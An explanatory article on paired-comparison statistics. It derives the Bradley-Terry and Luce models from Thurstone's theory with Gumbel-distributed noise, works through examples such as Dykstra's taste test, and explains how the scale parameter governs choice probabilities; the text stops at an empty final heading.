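# How the Bradley-Terry model follows from Gumbel-distributed utilities, and what the scale parameter controls

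## What did Thurstone, and Bradley and Terry, propose?

The Bradley-Terry model describes choices between two options. It gives every option a positive number, its strength, and sets the probability that an option wins a comparison equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses that include chess, wine tasting, journal citations and the development of large language models. The formula doesn't explain why choices vary, but an older theory, which the psychologist Louis L. Thurstone published in 1927, does. In Thurstone's theory, the judge's perception of each option fluctuates, and the option that looks better at that moment wins. With one change to its assumptions, this theory yields the Bradley-Terry formula.

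### A judge who is not consistent

Suppose one person lifts the same two weights several hundred times and reports each time which is heavier. If the weights are close, the answers will not always agree. Thurstone started from this inconsistency in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He supposed that each option evokes a response in the judge, which he called the "discriminal process". He deliberately left this process undefined, so it might be mental, neural or chemical. The response to a given option varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value.

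In later vocabulary, the most common value is the option's utility, u, and the value on a particular occasion is its perceived utility, U. The two differ by a random noise term, ε, which takes a new value at every comparison:

U₁ = u₁ + ε₁ and U₂ = u₂ + ε₂

Thurstone wrote of scale values rather than "utility", which is an economist's term. He had greyness, loudness and the excellence of handwriting in mind as much as preference.

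Thurstone gave the derivation in a companion paper of the same year, *Psychophysical Analysis*. He assumed that the judge always reports the option with the larger perceived utility, however small the margin. Over many trials, the margin U₁ − U₂ averages to the utility difference, Δ = u₁ − u₂. If the noise on the two options is normal (bell-shaped) and uncorrelated, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the margin is also normal, with standard deviation √(s₁² + s₂²). Option 1 wins whenever the margin is positive, so its share of wins is the area under the margin's bell curve to the right of zero.

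An experimenter works backwards. The observed share of wins shows how many standard deviations the centre of the curve lies above zero; Thurstone wrote this number as x₁₂. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of the margin recovers the utility difference. With a correlation r between the two noise terms, the result is the law of comparative judgment:

u₁ − u₂ = x₁₂ √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

In this form the law is hard to use. If every pair of options had its own correlation, each new observation would bring a new unknown with it. Thurstone therefore set out five cases:

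- Case I keeps the full equation for a single judge but takes r as constant, and then needs at least five options before the observations outnumber the unknowns.
- Case II applies the equation to a group of judges.
- Case III sets r to zero.
- Case IV lets the standard deviations differ only slightly.
- Case V makes them all equal.

In Case V the common standard deviation can serve as the unit of measurement, and the square root shrinks to √2:

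u₁ − u₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂

For example, if a judge prefers option 1 in 75 per cent of trials, x₁₂ is 0.674 and the two utilities are 0.95 units apart. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and wanted an experimental test before anyone assumed equal standard deviations.

Thurstone justified the normal curve differently in two papers, but in both he treated the shape of the noise as something that evidence could overturn. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* he denied that normality was an assumption, at least for a single judge. He argued that the psychological scale does not exist until someone constructs it, and he constructed it so that the responses to any one option would form a normal curve. That definition could still fail, because the spacing worked out from one option has to agree with the spacing worked out from its neighbours. He reported that a rectangular distribution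 fits badly and suggested that others, such as a triangular one, "might be tried". In *Psychophysical Analysis*, however, he listed normality among his assumptions and admitted that it had failed for certain stimuli.

### From a utility difference to a probability

The comparison process also works with distributions other than the bell curve. To see why, it helps to use the cumulative distribution function, F(x), which gives the probability that a random quantity is at or below x. F(x) rises from zero to one as x increases.

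Option 1 wins when u₁ + ε₁ is greater than u₂ + ε₂. Rearranged, that condition reads ε₂ − ε₁ < Δ. So the probability that option 1 wins is

P(1 beats 2) = F(Δ)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference, ε₂ − ε₁. (Exact ties have probability zero when the noise is continuous.) Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, defined a whole class of Thurstone models in this spirit: fixed utilities, independent noise from one common distribution, and a judge who picks the largest sum. Each choice of noise distribution gives a different F and hence a different model.

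In every model of this class, both noise terms come from the same distribution, so their difference is symmetric about zero. Equal utilities therefore give a probability of one half, and F(−Δ) = 1 − F(Δ), which makes the two options' probabilities add up to one. Adding the same amount to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the formula depends only on the utility difference Δ.

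In Case V, F is the cumulative function of a normal variable with standard deviation √2, so the probability is Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative function. Many statisticians absorb the √2 into the unit. Cattelan (2012) does so in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, in an analysis of 303 Vienna students who said where they would rather spend a semester abroad. London has a value of 0.982 and Paris 0.561, a difference of 0.421, so the probability of choosing London is Φ(0.421), or 0.66. In the raw data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference; splitting the undecided evenly also gives London 66 per cent. In Thurstone's unit the same difference would be 0.60, so a utility difference means little unless its unit is known.

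### The Bradley-Terry formula

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry came to paired comparisons from food. Tasters tire quickly and use scoring scales in different ways, as Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, explained, whereas almost anyone can say which of two samples is better. In 1952 he and Terry proposed that each item i has a strength πᵢ, a positive number, and that

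P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

This formula does not assume a fluctuating response. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, later described it as a heuristic extension of the two-item case, where the two probabilities of winning are themselves a measure of worth. Doubling every strength leaves every probability unchanged, so Bradley and Terry fixed the total strength at one. The formula restricts the probabilities substantially. Ten items form 45 pairs, whose probabilities could in principle be unrelated, but the model determines them all from nine free numbers.

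The same model has other forms. Dividing the probability that i wins by the probability that it loses gives the odds, πᵢ/πⱼ. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is ln πᵢ − ln πⱼ, a plain difference. If one takes the logarithm of an item's strength as its utility, then

P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The S-shaped curve σ is the logistic function. This version of the model implicitly sets the scale parameter γ, the positive number that controls the spread of the noise, to one. In general, πᵢ equals exp(uᵢ/γ) up to a common factor, and the probability is σ(Δ/γ). *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the version with γ = 1 by default, and its γᵢ is a strength, not the scale parameter.

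In 1960, Otto Dykstra reported a taste test of four variations of one product, and Bradley reanalysed it. This example shows how the forms are related. The strengths are Bradley's estimates, and the utilities follow from them with γ equal to one.

| Product | Strength π | Utility ln π | Utility with product 1 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1082 | −2.224 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5193 | −0.655 | 1.569 |
| 3 | 0.2294 | −1.472 | 0.751 |
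| 4 | 0.1431 | −1.944 | 0.280 |

The odds that product 2 beats product 1 are 0.5193/0.1082, or 4.80 to 1. The logarithm of 4.80 is 1.569, which is also the difference between the two utilities in either column. The model therefore gives product 2 a probability of σ(1.569) = 0.83 of winning, where σ is the logistic function. The tasters preferred it in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80 per cent. The model also predicts how products 3 and 4 would compare, although nobody compared them with each other. Their utilities differ by 0.472, so the odds are 1.60 to 1 and product 3 should win 62 per cent of the time. Bradley tested the model's fit and found no reason to doubt it for these data.

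The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the formula for chess before Bradley and Terry did, in a paper that Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, dates to 1928 and many others cite as 1929. Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others, and he tried his method on the New York tournament of 1924. He asserted the formula without deriving it. The researchers who revived the subject in the 1950s did not cite him and may not have known of his paper. The earliest citation of it in the field that Glickman gives is from 1955, while David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, credit the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser with bringing it to statisticians' attention only in the mid-1960s. Lester Ford also proposed the model independently, in 1957.

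Zermelo may be partly to blame for the neglect of his work. According to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000), he never stressed that the ratio of two strengths is an odds, and he missed the value of taking logarithms. Bradley and Terry recognized that value and advised readers to judge differences between items on the logarithmic scale.

### Normal noise and Gumbel noise

Bradley showed in 1953, following a suggestion from the statistician R. A. Fisher, that the logarithms ln πᵢ in the Bradley-Terry model correspond to Thurstone's scale values. In Case V the probability of winning is an area under a normal curve. Bradley replaced that curve with the very similar logistic density, ¼ sech²(y/2). The area to the right of −(ln πᵢ − ln πⱼ) is then exactly πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Both models therefore have the form F(Δ), where F is normal for Thurstone and logistic for Bradley and Terry,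 and in practice they usually give similar fits.

Bradley's substitution concerns the noise difference but leaves open what kind of noise on each option would produce a logistic difference. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that independent noise from the Gumbel distribution produces one, a result Luce and Suppes reported in 1965. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided curve that Yellott calls the double exponential.

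Thurstone assumed normal noise, which leads to Case V, a different model from Bradley-Terry. The derivation of the Bradley-Terry model keeps his comparison process but replaces the normal distribution with the Gumbel, also called the double exponential. Yellott doubts that Thurstone would have chosen this distribution by chance, because it was practically unknown until Fisher and Tippett's work on extreme values in 1928. Had he chosen it, Yellott remarks, he would in effect have discovered the Choice Axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this axiom, the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on which other options are available.

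### Whose noise is it?

For Thurstone, the noise was primarily variation within one judge, whose impressions of the same weight differ from trial to trial. He thought practice probably reduces this variation. In his example, two lights look about as bright to a trained observer as to a novice, so the utilities are about the same, but the trained observer has less noise and tells the lights apart more reliably.

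Case II already fits this reading less well, because each member of a group judges each pair only once and the variation now includes differences between people. Thurstone conceded that normality becomes a real assumption in this case, though a safe one as long as prejudices for or against particular features do not split the group. He made that assumption in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, which applies Case V to a group of observers.

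Economists then attributed the noise to what the analyst cannot observe, rather than to the chooser. A commuter may know exactly why she takes the bus and take it every day. An analyst who sees fares and travel times, but not her dislike of parking, cannot predict her choice with certainty and so treats the unseen part of her utility as a random draw. The economist Daniel McFadden, who built his discrete choice models on the work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, described in Access Magazine how a distribution of tastes across people leads to choice probabilities that depend on the cost and other attributes of each option.

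The mathematics is the same on both readings, and we cannot tell them apart from a single round of choices. A probability of 75 per cent may describe one person who wavers, or a population in which three quarters always choose one option and the rest always choose the other. Asking the same people again would separate the two, because only people who waver would sometimes switch. Practice reduces a judge's noise, whereas an analyst reduces noise by measuring more of the factors behind a choice, for example by adding a survey question about parking.

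## Why does the difference between two Gumbel utilities follow a logistic curve?

Whether the noise belongs to the judge or to the analyst, the calculation is the same. Suppose that the perceived utility of each option follows a Gumbel distribution located at the option's utility, that the two draws are independent, and that both distributions have the same scale γ. Option i then beats option j with probability

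P(i beats j) = σ((uᵢ − uⱼ)/γ)

where σ is the logistic function. One proof is a short integral. Another turns the comparison into a race between two random waiting times, which also explains where Bradley and Terry's strengths come from and works for any number of options.

### The Gumbel distribution

A perceived utility U has a Gumbel distribution with location u and scale γ when its cumulative function is

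F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − u)/γ))

The exponential inside an exponential accounts for the name "double exponential", although some authors use that name for the Laplace distribution, a different curve. Differentiating F gives the density:

f(x) = (1/γ) exp(−(x − u)/γ) exp(−exp(−(x − u)/γ))

The right tail of this curve is much heavier than the left. To the right of u, the last factor soon approaches one, so the density decays like an ordinary exponential. To the left, the same factor falls almost to zero very quickly. With u = 0 and γ = 1, the probability of a draw above 3 is about 5 per cent, while the probability of a draw below −3 is about two in a billion. Gumbel noise therefore sometimes makes an option look far better than it is, but hardly ever far worse.

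Four facts summarize the distribution:

- The mode, or most common value, is u. The slope of ln f is (exp(−(x − u)/γ) − 1)/γ, which is zero only at x = u.
- The mean is u + γγ_E, where γ_E = 0.5772… is Euler's constant and has nothing to do with the scale γ.
- The variance is π²γ²/6. Here π is the circle constant, 3.14159…, and not a strength. The standard deviation is about 1.28γ.
- The skewness is about 1.14 for every u and γ. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero.

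The utility u is the most common perceived value, as in Thurstone's account, but unlike in his account it is not the average. The cumulative function equals 1/e, or about 0.37, at u, so about 63 per cent of draws lie above u.

Yellott, Hamilton and colleagues, and Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, use the inverse scale 1/γ, which they write as a, α and μ respectively, and keep the letter γ for Euler's constant. Hamilton and colleagues also locate each distribution by its mean instead of its mode. This shifts every option by the same amount, γγ_E, so it doesn't affect which option wins.

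Euler's constant and π²/6 look odd in a theory of choice, but both come out of a simple example. Switch on n light bulbs that do not age, so that a working bulb always has the same chance of failing in the next hour, however long it has burned. Such a lifetime follows an exponential distribution. If its rate is r, the bulb survives beyond time t with probability exp(−rt), and its lifetime has mean 1/r and variance 1/r². Let r be one. The probability that all n bulbs have failed by time ln n + x is

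(1 − exp(−x)/n)ⁿ

because each bulb survives to that time with probability exp(−ln n − x), which is exp(−x)/n. As n grows, the expression approaches exp(−exp(−x)), the Gumbel cumulative function with u = 0 and γ = 1. The failure time of the last bulb, less ln n, is therefore approximately a Gumbel variable.

Counting the failures one at a time gives the mean and variance. With n bulbs burning, the first failure takes 1/n on average, since n bulbs produce failures at n times the rate of one. The remaining bulbs are no more likely to fail than new ones, so the next failure takes a further 1/(n − 1) on average, and so on until the last bulb, which takes 1. The average time of the last failure is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. As n grows, this sum minus ln n approaches 0.5772, the limit that defines Euler's constant. The times between failures are independent, so their variances add up to 1 + 1/4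 + … + 1/n², which approaches π²/6. Multiplying the variable by γ and adding u gives the general formulas for the mean and variance.

Other starting distributions, including the normal, also have maxima that become Gumbel after suitable rescaling, and some authors use this fact to justify Gumbel noise in choices. EPFL's lecture slides *Binary choice* treat the noise as the maximum of many random quantities representing things like mood, experience and measurement error. Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological version that W. A. Thompson and Jagbir Singh proposed in 1967, in which a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the judge registers the average of the stimuli, the sensation is approximately normal and Thurstone's model follows. If the judge registers the strongest one, the sensation has an extreme value distribution, most notably the Gumbel. This account makes the Gumbel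 assumption less arbitrary, but it needs evidence that judges respond to the strongest stimulus. The proofs of the logistic formula do not depend on this account.

### The integral

Suppose first that option i has the perceived utility x. It wins if Uⱼ falls below x. The two draws are independent, so the value of Uᵢ has no bearing on Uⱼ, and the probability of winning is Fⱼ(x), the cumulative function of option j at x. Averaging over all values of x, each weighted by the density of option i, gives

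P(i beats j) = ∫ fᵢ(x) Fⱼ(x) dx

with x running from −∞ to ∞. The substitution

t = exp(−(x − uᵢ)/γ)

makes the integral easy. It changes three things.

- **Limits.** As x rises from −∞ to ∞, t falls from ∞ to 0.
- **Density.** Differentiating t gives dt = −(t/γ) dx. In terms of t, the density fᵢ(x) is (t/γ) exp(−t). So fᵢ(x) dx equals −exp(−t) dt, and reversing the limits, so that t runs upwards from 0 to ∞, removes the minus sign.
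- **Cumulative function.** Since x − uⱼ = (x − uᵢ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ), the inner exponential of Fⱼ splits into a product: exp(−(x − uⱼ)/γ) = kt, where k = exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)/γ). The factor k does not depend on x, and Fⱼ(x) becomes exp(−kt).

What remains is the integral of a single exponential:

P(i beats j) = ∫ exp(−t) exp(−kt) dt = ∫ exp(−(1 + k)t) dt = 1/(1 + k)

with t running from 0 to ∞. Putting back the value of k gives

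P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)/γ)) = σ((uᵢ − uⱼ)/γ)

The proof uses independence in its first line, where Fⱼ(x) does not depend on option i's utility. It uses the common scale where Fⱼ becomes exp(−kt). If the options had different scales γᵢ and γⱼ, the exponent would contain t raised to the power γᵢ/γⱼ, and the two exponentials would no longer combine into one whose exponent is linear in t.

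For example, suppose option 1 has utility 3, option 2 has utility 1, and the noise has scale 2. The utility difference is 2, so k = exp(−2/2) = 0.368, and option 1 wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.731.

### The distribution of the difference

The same integral gives the whole distribution of the margin Uᵢ − Uⱼ, not only the probability that it is positive. The margin is at most d exactly when Uᵢ does not exceed Uⱼ + d. Adding d to a Gumbel variable only moves its location, from uⱼ to uⱼ + d. So this is another comparison of two Gumbel variables with the same scale, and the formula applies again:

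P(Uᵢ − Uⱼ ≤ d) = σ((d − Δ)/γ), where Δ = uᵢ − uⱼ

A variable with this cumulative function has a logistic distribution with mean Δ and scale γ. Its density is

(1/γ) exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z))², where z = (d − Δ)/γ

The margin's density is a symmetric bell around Δ, even though each utility's density is skewed to the right. All Thurstone models share this symmetry, because both options have the same noise distribution. A very favourable view of option i raises the margin as much as an equally favourable view of option j lowers it, and the two are equally rare.

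The mean of the noise also cancels, for a similar reason. The noise raises the average perceived utility of both options by γγ_E, and subtraction removes this shift. In the example, the average perceived utilities are 4.15 and 2.15 instead of 3 and 1, but the average margin is still 2. The variances add, as they did with normal noise, so the margin has variance π²γ²/6 + π²γ²/6 = π²γ²/3 and a standard deviation of about 1.81γ. In the example, the standard deviation is 3.63, well above the utility difference of 2, which is why the weaker option still wins more than a quarter of the time.

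The difference between the two utilities has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Excess kurtosis measures tail weight and is zero for the normal distribution. It is 2.4 for a single Gumbel variable, and subtracting an independent copy halves it to 1.2, the value for every logistic distribution.

This density is also the one that Bradley substituted for Thurstone's normal curve. He wrote it with the hyperbolic secant, sech(y) = 2/(exp(y) + exp(−y)). Squaring sech(y/2) and dividing by four gives

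¼ sech²(y/2) = 1/(exp(y/2) + exp(−y/2))² = exp(−y)/(1 + exp(−y))²

where the last step multiplies top and bottom by exp(−y). The result is the logistic density with mean zero and γ = 1. In 1953 Bradley called it the "squared hyperbolic secant" density, and by 1982 Bradley was calling it the logistic. For a general scale, the density of the margin is sech²((d − Δ)/(2γ))/(4γ).

The logistic distribution describes the difference between the two options' noise terms. Short accounts of the substitution, such as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model*, are easy to misread as giving each option its own logistic noise. Independent logistic noise on each option would not give the Bradley-Terry formula, because the difference between two independent logistic variables is not logistic.

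### The race

The integral proves the formula but leaves it looking like a lucky cancellation. An older-looking version of the same fact, about waiting times, makes the result easier to see. Convert each perceived utility into a time:

T = exp(−U/γ)

A higher perceived utility gives a shorter time, so the option with the larger U has the smaller T. To find the distribution of T, note that T exceeds t exactly when U is below −γ ln t. Putting that value into the Gumbel cumulative function gives

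P(T > t) = exp(−exp(ln t + u/γ)) = exp(−t exp(u/γ))

This is the survival probability of an exponential waiting time with constant rate exp(u/γ). A choice between options with Gumbel noise is therefore equivalent to a race between exponential waiting times, in which the option with the shortest time wins.

Let the two rates be rᵢ and rⱼ. Option i arrives close to time t with density rᵢ exp(−rᵢt), and option j is still on its way at that time with probability exp(−rⱼt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives

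P(i arrives first) = ∫ rᵢ exp(−(rᵢ + rⱼ)t) dt = rᵢ/(rᵢ + rⱼ)

The answer is just option i's share of the total rate. It is also the original Bradley-Terry formula, with the rates as strengths. So

πᵢ = exp(uᵢ/γ)

up to a common factor, which would change the unit of time but not the order of arrival. Dividing the top and bottom of πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) by πᵢ gives 1/(1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)/γ)), as the integral did. The variable t in the integral was in fact a waiting time too, in a unit that makes option i's rate equal to one.

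With γ = 2, option 1, which has utility 3, has rate exp(1.5) = 4.48, and option 2, which has utility 1, has rate exp(0.5) = 1.65. Option 1 therefore wins with probability 4.48/(4.48 + 1.65) = 0.731, the same as before. On average, option 1 arrives after 0.22 units of time and option 2 after 0.61, but the order can be reversed in a single comparison. If the perceived utilities happen to be 3.4 and 4.0, the arrival times are exp(−1.7) = 0.183 and exp(−2.0) = 0.135, so option 2 has both the higher perceived utility and the earlier arrival.

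The race lets us interpret strength as an arrival rate, which the formula alone does not. An option with twice the strength of another arrives at twice the rate, which corresponds to a utility advantage of γ ln 2, or about 0.69γ. Adding a fixed amount to an option's utility multiplies its rate by a fixed factor.

The race also gives a practical way to estimate the strengths from data. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, describe the race as the standard Thurstonian interpretation of the model and credit a 1988 book by Persi Diaconis. They imagine that every recorded comparison had an unseen finishing time. A race between i and j ends at the total rate πᵢ + πⱼ, so it lasts 1/(πᵢ + πⱼ) on average. A natural estimate of an option's strength is then its number of wins divided by the total expected duration of its races, just as one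 estimates the failure rate of bulbs by dividing failures by hours burned. The expected durations depend on the strengths, so the method starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the values settle. Without prior information, they settle at the maximum likelihood estimates.

In Dykstra's taste test, a product's wins divided by its total expected comparison time do give its estimated strength. Product 2 met product 1 in 140 comparisons, product 3 in 63 and product 4 in 58. With Bradley's estimates of the strengths, the expected durations are 140/0.6275, 63/0.7487 and 58/0.6624, a total of about 395 units of time. Product 2 won 205 of the comparisons, and 205/395 is 0.519, which is its estimated strength. The times are a device for calculation, and the data contain only the winners.

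### What the winner's perceived utility reveals

Gumbel noise has a further property that the race makes visible. The density of the event "i arrives first, at time t" is rᵢ exp(−(rᵢ + rⱼ)t). One can write it as the product of two factors:

[rᵢ/(rᵢ + rⱼ)] × [(rᵢ + rⱼ) exp(−(rᵢ + rⱼ)t)]

The first factor is the probability that i wins, and the second is the density of the finishing time. Because the second factor is the same for both options, the finishing time is independent of which one won. Hamilton and colleagues use the corresponding factorization for their version of the integral. They pull out πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) and observe that the remaining integrand is the density of another Gumbel variable, which integrates to one.

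In terms of utility, the winning option looks equally good on average whichever option it is. The larger of the two perceived utilities has a Gumbel distribution with scale γ and location

γ ln(exp(uᵢ/γ) + exp(uⱼ/γ))

In the example, this location is 3.63 and the mean is 4.78. Option 2's perceived utility averages only 2.15 over all comparisons, but it averages 4.78 in the comparisons option 2 wins, the same as option 1's average when option 1 wins. Weaker options win less often, but when they do win, their perceived utility is no lower on average.

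### More than two options

Thurstone developed his law for pairs, but nothing in the race limits it to two entrants. Suppose a judge faces a set S of options and picks the one with the highest perceived utility. Option i arrives first at time t if it arrives then and every other option is still on its way. The probabilities of the independent waits multiply, so the rates in the exponent add up:

P(i chosen from S) = ∫ rᵢ exp(−Rt) dt = rᵢ/R

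where R is the sum of the rates of all the options in S. Written with utilities, the result is

P(i chosen from S) = exp(uᵢ/γ) / Σ exp(uₖ/γ)

where the sum runs over every option k in S. Psychologists call this Luce's rule, and economists call it the multinomial logit model. Yellott proves it by this route. For two options it reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

Bierlaire derives the same formula without a race. He combines the rivals of option i into one composite rival, whose perceived utility is the largest of theirs. This largest utility is below x only if every rival's utility is, so its cumulative function is the product of the rivals' cumulative functions. Multiplying Gumbel cumulative functions with a common scale adds their inner exponentials, so the product is also a Gumbel cumulative function with scale γ. Its location is γ ln Σ exp(uₖ/γ), where the sum is over the rivals. The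 choice is now between option i and the composite rival, so the logistic formula gives the probability of choosing i.

Adding a third option with utility 0 to the earlier pair gives the following values, still with γ = 2.

| Option | Utility u | Rate exp(u/2) | Mean arrival time | Probability, options 1 and 2 on offer | Probability, all three on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.482 | 0.223 | 0.731 | 0.629 |
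| 2 | 1 | 1.649 | 0.607 | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | 0.140 |

Bierlaire's method gives the same probability for option 1. The two rival options have a combined rate of 2.649, so the composite rival has utility 2 ln 2.649 = 1.95. Option 1's utility is 1.05 higher, so its probability of being chosen is σ(1.05/2) = 0.63. The composite has a higher utility than either rival alone because it has two chances of a high draw.

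Adding option 3 lowers the probabilities of options 1 and 2 by the same proportion, so the odds of option 1 against option 2 stay at 4.482 to 1.649, or 2.72 to 1. Option 3 wins some of the races, but it does not slow down option 1 or option 2.

### The Choice Axiom and Holman and Marley's theorem

Luce had made this constancy of odds his starting point in 1959, without any noise at all. Let p_T(i) be the probability that a judge chooses option i from a full set T, and p_S(i) the probability of choosing it from a smaller set S taken from T. The Choice Axiom requires that, for every such S and every option i in it,

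p_S(i) = p_T(i) / Σ p_T(k)

where the sum runs over the options k in S. When some options disappear, in other words, the probabilities of the rest grow by a common factor until they again add up to one. In the table, removing option 3 turns 0.629 into 0.629/(0.629 + 0.231), which is 0.731.

Luce argued for the axiom by considering choices made in stages. Hamilton and colleagues explain that he thought people often narrow a large set to a smaller one before choosing. The probability of first narrowing T to S and then choosing i is p_S(i) multiplied by Σ_{k∈S} p_T(k). For a simple decision, he argued, this product should not depend on the intermediate set S. The product equals p_T(i) when S is T, so it must equal p_T(i) for every such S, which is the axiom. He accepted that the intermediate categories probably do affect the outcome of complex choices.

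The axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive strength such that the probability of choosing it from any set is its share of the set's total strength. If the axiom holds, setting πᵢ = p_T(i) gives such strengths directly from the definition. Conversely, division shows that shares of a total satisfy the axiom. The strengths are unique up to a common factor. Luce's rule and the Choice Axiom are therefore equivalent, and the Bradley-Terry model is Luce's rule applied to pairs.

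For choices between pairs, the axiom implies that odds multiply. If a judge prefers A to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, the judge must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. With Gumbel noise, the corresponding utility differences are γ ln 2 and γ ln 3, which add to γ ln 6.

Luce's monograph left open what noise would make Thurstone's theory agree with the Choice Axiom. According to Yellott, Luce asked which distribution on the separate options would make their differences logistic, and whether any distribution would reproduce the axiom for sets larger than a pair. Holman and Marley answered both questions, and Luce and Suppes reported the result in 1965. Holman and Marley proved that a Thurstone model with independent Gumbel noise of a common scale is equivalent to the Choice Axiom for choices from sets of every size. The race proves one direction, from Gumbel noise to Luce's rule. For the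 other direction, any probabilities that satisfy the axiom have strengths πᵢ, and if each option is given the utility γ ln πᵢ, the race returns the original probabilities. Holman and Marley did not settle whether the Gumbel was the only distribution with this property.

Later writers credit the derivation to different people. Train (2003), in *Logit*, names only Marley, again as cited by Luce and Suppes. Hamilton and colleagues credit Thompson and Singh with the Gumbel derivation for pairs, and connect Holman and Marley with a version based on exponential variables. These attributions differ less than they seem to, because the negative logarithm of an exponential variable is a Gumbel variable.

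## What does the scale parameter change, and what is special about the value one?

In the logistic formula, γ appears only as the divisor of the utility difference Δ. The table shows its effect for one chooser whose utilities stay fixed while the noise grows. The first option is one unit of utility better than the second.

| Scale γ | Log-odds Δ/γ | Odds on the better option | Probability of the better option | Difference needed for a 75% preference |
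|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 54.6 to 1 | 0.982 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.881 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.731 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 0.622 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.28 to 1 | 0.562 | 4.39 |

The better option has the same advantage in every row, but the random part of the margin has a standard deviation of about 1.81γ, which grows from 0.45 in the first row to 7.26 in the last. One unit of utility is therefore more than two standard deviations in the first row and about a seventh of a standard deviation in the last.

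The scale doubles from each row to the next, which halves the log-odds and takes the square root of the odds. The better option's probability falls less evenly, by 10, 15, 11 and 6 percentage points with successive doublings.

### Odds, thresholds and slopes

The odds on the first option are the ratio of the two strengths, exp(u₁/γ)/exp(u₂/γ), which gives

odds = exp(Δ/γ) and log-odds = Δ/γ

A 75 per cent preference means odds of 3 to 1, so it requires a utility difference of γ ln 3, or about 1.10γ. A 90 per cent preference means odds of 9 to 1 and requires exactly twice that difference, because 9 is 3 squared. A 99 per cent preference requires about 4.60γ. The scale γ therefore determines how large a difference must be for the chooser to detect it reliably.

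To see how the probability responds to a small change in utility, differentiate P = σ(Δ/γ) with respect to Δ:

dP/dΔ = P(1 − P)/γ

The curve is steepest at Δ = 0, where P is one half and the slope is 1/(4γ). For nearly equal options, P is therefore close to 1/2 + Δ/(4γ). An advantage of 0.2 makes P about 55 per cent when γ is 1 and about 51 per cent when γ is 4.

Away from the centre, extra noise can make the curve steeper. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on how people form and drop ties in a network, separates the slope into the factors 1/γ and P(1 − P). A larger γ shrinks the first factor, but it also moves P towards one half, where the second factor is greatest. For a pair with Δ = 4, the slope is 0.018 at γ = 1, rises to 0.052 at γ = 2 and falls back to 0.029 at γ = 8. A small improvement to an option that is far behind therefore raises its chances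 only slightly with a precise judge, and somewhat more with a noisy one.

Changing γ from 1 to any other value raises the odds to the power 1/γ, because exp(Δ/γ) is exp(Δ) to that power. Hamilton and colleagues describe a match that also raises odds to a power, in which two players keep playing games until one is r wins ahead. Suppose that player 1 wins each game with probability q and wins the match after losing k games. Player 1 has then won k + r games, and this particular sequence of results has probability qᵏ⁺ʳ(1 − q)ᵏ. Swapping every win with a loss gives a sequence in which player 2 wins the match, with probability qᵏ(1 − q)ᵏ⁺ʳ. The ratio of the two probabilities is (q/(1 − q))ʳ for every k, so player 1's odds of winning the match are the odds of winning one game, raised to the power r.

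Longer matches reduce the role of chance, as a smaller γ does. If a single game follows the row for γ = 1, the stronger player wins it with probability 0.731. Requiring a lead of two games to win the match raises the stronger player's probability of winning to 0.881, the value for γ = 0.5, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 0.982, the value for γ = 0.25.

### Which pairs change most

Differentiating with respect to γ instead of Δ gives

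dP/dγ = −(Δ/γ²) P(1 − P)

When Δ is positive, the derivative is negative, so more noise always reduces the probability of choosing the better option. The effect is zero when the two utilities are equal, because Δ is zero, and almost zero when they are very different, because P(1 − P) is tiny.

A given percentage change in γ has the largest effect at an intermediate value of Δ/γ. With x = Δ/γ, the derivative becomes −(1/γ) xσ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and the factor xσ(x)(1 − σ(x)) peaks where x tanh(x/2) = 1, at x ≈ 1.54. The better option then wins about 82 per cent of the time, and a one per cent increase in γ lowers that figure by about 0.22 percentage points. This is why the largest drop in the table comes between γ = 0.5 and γ = 1, as Δ/γ falls from 2 to 1.

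On the log-odds scale, however, the most lopsided pairs change most, since the derivative of Δ/γ with respect to γ is −Δ/γ². If the better option wins 999 times in 1,000 when γ is 1, doubling γ reduces the odds from 999 to 1 to about 31.6 to 1, so the weaker option wins about once in 33. The better option's win rate falls by only about three percentage points, but upsets become about 30 times as common, which matters more to someone who cares about rare errors.

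### No noise and unlimited noise

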